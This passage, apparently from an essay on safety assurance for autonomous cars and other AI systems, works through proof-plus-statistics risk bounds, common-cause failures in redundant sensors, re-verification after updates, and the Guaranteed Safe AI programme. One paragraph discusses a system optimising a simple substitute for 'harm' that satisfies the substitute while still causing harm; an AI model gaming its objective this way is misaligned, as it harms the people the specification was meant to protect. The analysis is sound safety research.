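| Pipeline | One method processes the input and passes its result to the other | The later part acts on the earlier part's mistakes |
| Divide and conquer | Each method handles the subproblems that suit it | The system assigns a situation to the wrong method |
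| Protective wrapper | Rules limit what a learned component may do | Tight limits block good actions, and loose ones allow bad ones |
| Voting | Each method solves the whole problem, and the system combines the answers | The answers conflict or contain the same mistake |

Even voting is harder than it sounds. If one planner steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands would send the system straight into it. The system has to choose one complete plan, but when there are only two planners and they disagree, neither plan has a majority.

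The list doesn't include a method for choosing among the patterns. A reasonable rule of thumb is to write a model where engineers can state the requirement and measure its inputs, and to use learning where examples are easier to supply than rules. The choice should also depend on who must check the decision. DAISY, a prototype that Farrell and colleagues describe, suggests diagnoses and tests for patients arriving at an emergency department. Its designers used rules that clinicians specified, so that staff could examine the reasoning behind each suggestion.

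Current performance is a less stable guide for choosing between rules and data-based methods. Rules led the nuPlan planning benchmark in 2023, but a handbook that recommended them for planning for that reason would have needed revision within two years.

The deeper gap is in reasoning about how the parts behave when combined. Seshia and colleagues wrote that engineers had theories for composing digital circuits and embedded systems but none yet for systems with AI components. The usual theory needs a contract for each part, and nobody can write a full one for a pedestrian detector. Later work by Seshia and others, summarised by Dalrymple and colleagues, tries to infer these contracts automatically from the whole system. If that works on large systems, engineers could start with a requirement such as "do not hit anything" and work out which errors they can tolerate in each component.

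### Combining proofs with statistics

A proof about decisions and a test of perception produce different kinds of result, and a safety case needs both. Suppose engineers prove that a car never hits the vehicle ahead as long as perception keeps its distance error below 10 per cent. Let *B* be the event that perception breaks this bound during a trip, and *C* a collision that results from acting on a wrong distance. The proof covers every trip on which *B* does not happen, so *C* can happen only on trips where *B* does. Therefore

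P(*C*) ≤ P(*B*)

The probability of failure from this cause is at most P(*B*), the probability that perception breaks its bound. But the proof doesn't help engineers estimate P(*B*), which depends entirely on perception, so they still have to count how often perception breaks its bound.

The limit may be pessimistic, because a car can misjudge a distance on an empty road without harm. If one breach in 50 leads to a collision, the true risk is a fiftieth of the limit. To claim the lower figure, engineers need data on what happens after a breach. Those data may not apply to a new version of the network, which may fail in different circumstances.

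The proof also depends on other assumptions, and engineers can add up the chances that each one fails. Suppose that in an hour of driving, perception breaks its bound with probability 1 in 10,000, the vehicle ahead stops faster than the proof allows with probability 1 in 100,000, and the brakes fall short with probability 1 in 10 million. The total, about 1.1 in 10,000, is an upper limit on the chance that at least one assumption fails, even if the failures tend to occur together. It also helps engineers decide where to spend money, since even perfect brakes would leave the total almost unchanged.

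A safety guarantee also weakens the longer a system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that a model of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If engineers prove that a system is safe within the model for *n* steps, it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a car that completes 36,000 decision cycles in an hour-long trip, an ε of one in a million guarantees safety with a probability of only 96.5 per cent. To reduce the chance of failure to 1 in 10,000 per trip, engineers would need an ε of about one in 360 million. Errors in successive cycles usually come in clusters, so they would affect fewer trips than calculated here, but engineers would have to measure the clustering before they could rely on it.

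Redundancy is the usual way to reduce such numbers. Suppose a car has two perception channels, such as a camera and a radar, and either one is enough to keep it safe. Each fails with probability 1 in 10,000 on a one-hour trip. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as heavy rain or a fault in a shared clock. The shared failures have a probability of 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 1 in a million. The independent failures add only about 1 in 100 million. The pair is therefore about a hundred times more likely to fail than if all failures were independent.

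| Share of each channel's failures that disable both | Trips on which both fail, per 100 million |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.01% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |
| 10% | 1,001 |

A third channel would not help if the same causes disabled it too. Redundancy also adds false alarms if the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, because it then brakes for the false reports of both.

To come close to the failure rate of two independent channels, engineers have to show that no more than about one failure in 10,000 affects both. By the rule of three, they would need to see 30,000 failures of one channel without the other failing at the same time. A channel that fails once in 10,000 hours would need 300 million hours to fail that often, as long as a direct test of the pair would take. Engineers can do better by deliberately looking for shared causes, for example by testing both channels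 in heavy rain, but they can only look for causes they have thought of, as with any list of hazards.

Confidence is harder to combine than risk. Suppose a road test supports the limit on perception errors with 95 per cent confidence, and engineers are 99 per cent sure that their proof is correct and that the software matches it. The doubts of 5 and 1 per cent can't simply be added to claim 94 per cent confidence overall, because the 95 per cent measures how reliable the test procedure is, while the 99 per cent is the engineers' own degree of belief. Bayesian methods can put both on one scale, if somebody can defend the 99 per cent without the records that Littlewood and Strigini found missing.

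Some teams already use such mixtures. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow pipes or cables in currents it can only partly predict. Its engineers verified the neural networks that interpret the sonar and parts of the complete control loop, and used simulation to validate their models. While the vehicle is running, software calculates which positions it could reach given the uncertainty in its surroundings. A structured safety argument combines the evidence from these methods, but there is no agreed way to calculate a single risk figure from it. Farrell and colleagues still call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

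### Renewing the evidence after an update

Harel and colleagues hope that software updates will let a maker correct a fault in every car at once, but they warn that an update released after too little testing could give every car a new fault. Producing all the safety evidence again for each release would be safest, but few makers could afford it, so they need to know which parts of the existing evidence still hold after an update.

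Separating the proof from the statistics limits what engineers have to redo when they change the system. If they change only the perception network, the proof about decisions still holds, but they have to estimate P(*B*) again. If they change only the planner, they have to repeat the proof, which a computer may be able to do overnight. They also have to redo some of the perception measurements, because a car that drives differently will encounter different scenes.

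Engineers can also reuse some statistical evidence about an old network when they assess a new one. Suppose the old network broke its error bound in at most 1 encounter in 1,000, and the two networks' outputs differ in 2 out of 1,000 recorded encounters. The new network can break the bound only where the old one did or where the two differ, so it breaks the bound in at most 3 encounters in 1,000. This comparison doesn't require the true distances, which are expensive to measure, so engineers can run it on very large amounts of recorded driving.

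The method is crude because it counts every difference as a possible error, even if the update was meant to correct one. The limit therefore gets looser with each release until engineers measure again. The method also assumes that the recordings represent the conditions in which the new version will drive. Engineers lack a more precise rule that accounts for both corrections and changes in where and how the car drives.

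Machines that learn while they work would make the problem much worse. Seshia and colleagues conclude that verification must either anticipate how the learner will change or continue as it changes. If each of 4,000 cars learned from its own journeys, the fleet would soon contain 4,000 different versions, and its combined crash record would not describe any one of them. Training one version centrally makes the cars less autonomous, on the strict definition, but lets the maker pool evidence from the whole fleet.

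### Two programmes with similar aims

Verified AI, the programme of Seshia and colleagues, keeps the basic scheme of formal verification. Engineers supply a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. A program then checks whether the property holds and usually gives a counterexample if it doesn't. All three inputs are hard to write for a system that learns, and the programme is mostly a plan for making them easier to write.

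Its most useful suggestion is that engineers require the whole car to keep a minimum distance from every object, instead of trying to specify the learned component. This removes part of the difficulty of specifying perception, but engineers still need evidence that the learned component reports objects reliably. The car will also brake for harmless objects, such as a plastic bag.

Guaranteed Safe AI has the same three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For driving, Dalrymple and colleagues would combine a rulebook with scenes written in a language such as Scenic. Monitors would check the assumptions on the road, and if they failed, a backup system would keep to a smaller set of safety rules. This is a position paper, and nobody had yet built in full the driving solution it sketches.

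The programme and autonomics differ on what an inspector has to understand. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an AI regardless of how developers produced it or whether anyone can interpret it, as long as a verifier can show that its actions meet the specification. Such a system would not qualify as trustworthy under Sifakis's 2026 definition, which requires engineers to examine the knowledge behind the actions. For a passenger, a sound limit on the chance of injury seems more valuable than an examination of that knowledge.

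Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4 per cent per decade as engineers understood structures better. The comparison is the best short argument for a new foundation, but better steel and regular inspection presumably also reduced collapses. Waymo's low injury rate shows that a fleet can also improve greatly before the theory exists.

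They also answer several objections to their programme, including that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee without making it false, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world. Both replies are fair, but a road test rests on fewer assumptions than a world model, mainly that tomorrow's traffic will resemble today's. They add that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, an accurate enough world model must be possible. That argument does not apply to cars, because a car can kill people without any planning.

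Another objection is that nobody can specify "harm", and that a system optimising a simple substitute will find ways to satisfy the substitute and still do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept the difficulty but say most other approaches share it. Supporters of learning at scale could answer that a network can learn from examples of good human driving without a definition of it. But they would still need a definition to judge whether the result was safe.

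A third objection is that proving even simple properties of software takes experts a great deal of work. The reply is to train AI systems to write the proofs and to check them with a program of a few hundred lines, so that nobody has to trust the AI. This reply has become more plausible since 2024 because AI systems have become much better at formal mathematics. Proofs that took less work would make it easier to re-verify a planner after each update, but they would not lower P(*B*), which depends on cameras, networks and streets.

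The three programmes agree more on what is missing than on what to call it. Seshia and colleagues identified the lack of a theory of composition before *Autonomics* appeared, which gives some independent support to the claim that new theory is needed. But they planned to fill the gap by extending formal methods, as the weak reading of autonomics would.

### Sharing the work with people

Sifakis and Harel concede that all this may not be enough. If we cannot have as much confidence in autonomous systems as we expect to have in airliners, they say, we should probably limit our ambitions for total autonomy and divide the work between people and machines. They make an exception only if someone invents a way to build systems that are correct by construction without an explicit model of the whole system.

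They least trust the division of work in which a machine drives and a person watches, which they call "a very risky idea". When the machine signals that it needs help, the person needs enough time and information to understand the situation, and the car must be in a state that a human can control when the person takes over. If a driver needs ten seconds to look up and understand what is happening, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in that time.

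A supervisor adds redundancy, because the pair fails only when both the machine and the person do. If the machine fails once in 10,000 hours and the person catches 99 of every 100 failures, the pair fails once in a million hours. But someone who supervises for 2,000 hours a year would see only one failure every five years, which encourages the automation complacency that Uber failed to guard against. Supervisors therefore become less reliable as the machine improves. Some failures are also shared, because darkness and fog affect both the machine and the person.

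Sharing works better when the person has a definite task and time to do it. DAISY suggests a diagnosis, and a clinician makes the final judgement. In another case study from Farrell and colleagues, a robot helps a person assemble a table. The robot hands over a table leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure are all right. Engineers can specify and test that handover because sensors can measure each condition.

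In more ambitious partnerships with people, the machine has to understand more. Rueß imagines a robotic copilot that would let one of the two pilots on a long flight sleep while the other flew with its help. It would handle the radio, interpret the weather and watch the pilot for mistakes, and might take control if smoke filled the cockpit. To explain a fault usefully, it would need a model of what the pilot believed was happening. The copilot would have less authority than a fully autonomous aircraft, but its engineers would have to specify how it should talk with a frightened pilot as well as how it should fly.

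Limiting autonomy can also mean limiting where a machine works. Engineers can install extra sensors in a restricted area, and Sifakis and Harel think platoons of lorries on motorways are feasible in the near future. How much each restriction reduces a machine's usefulness depends on the machine. A taxi that waits for approval at every junction is useless, but the operator of an electricity grid can spend an hour checking tomorrow's schedule before approving it and lose very little by the delay.
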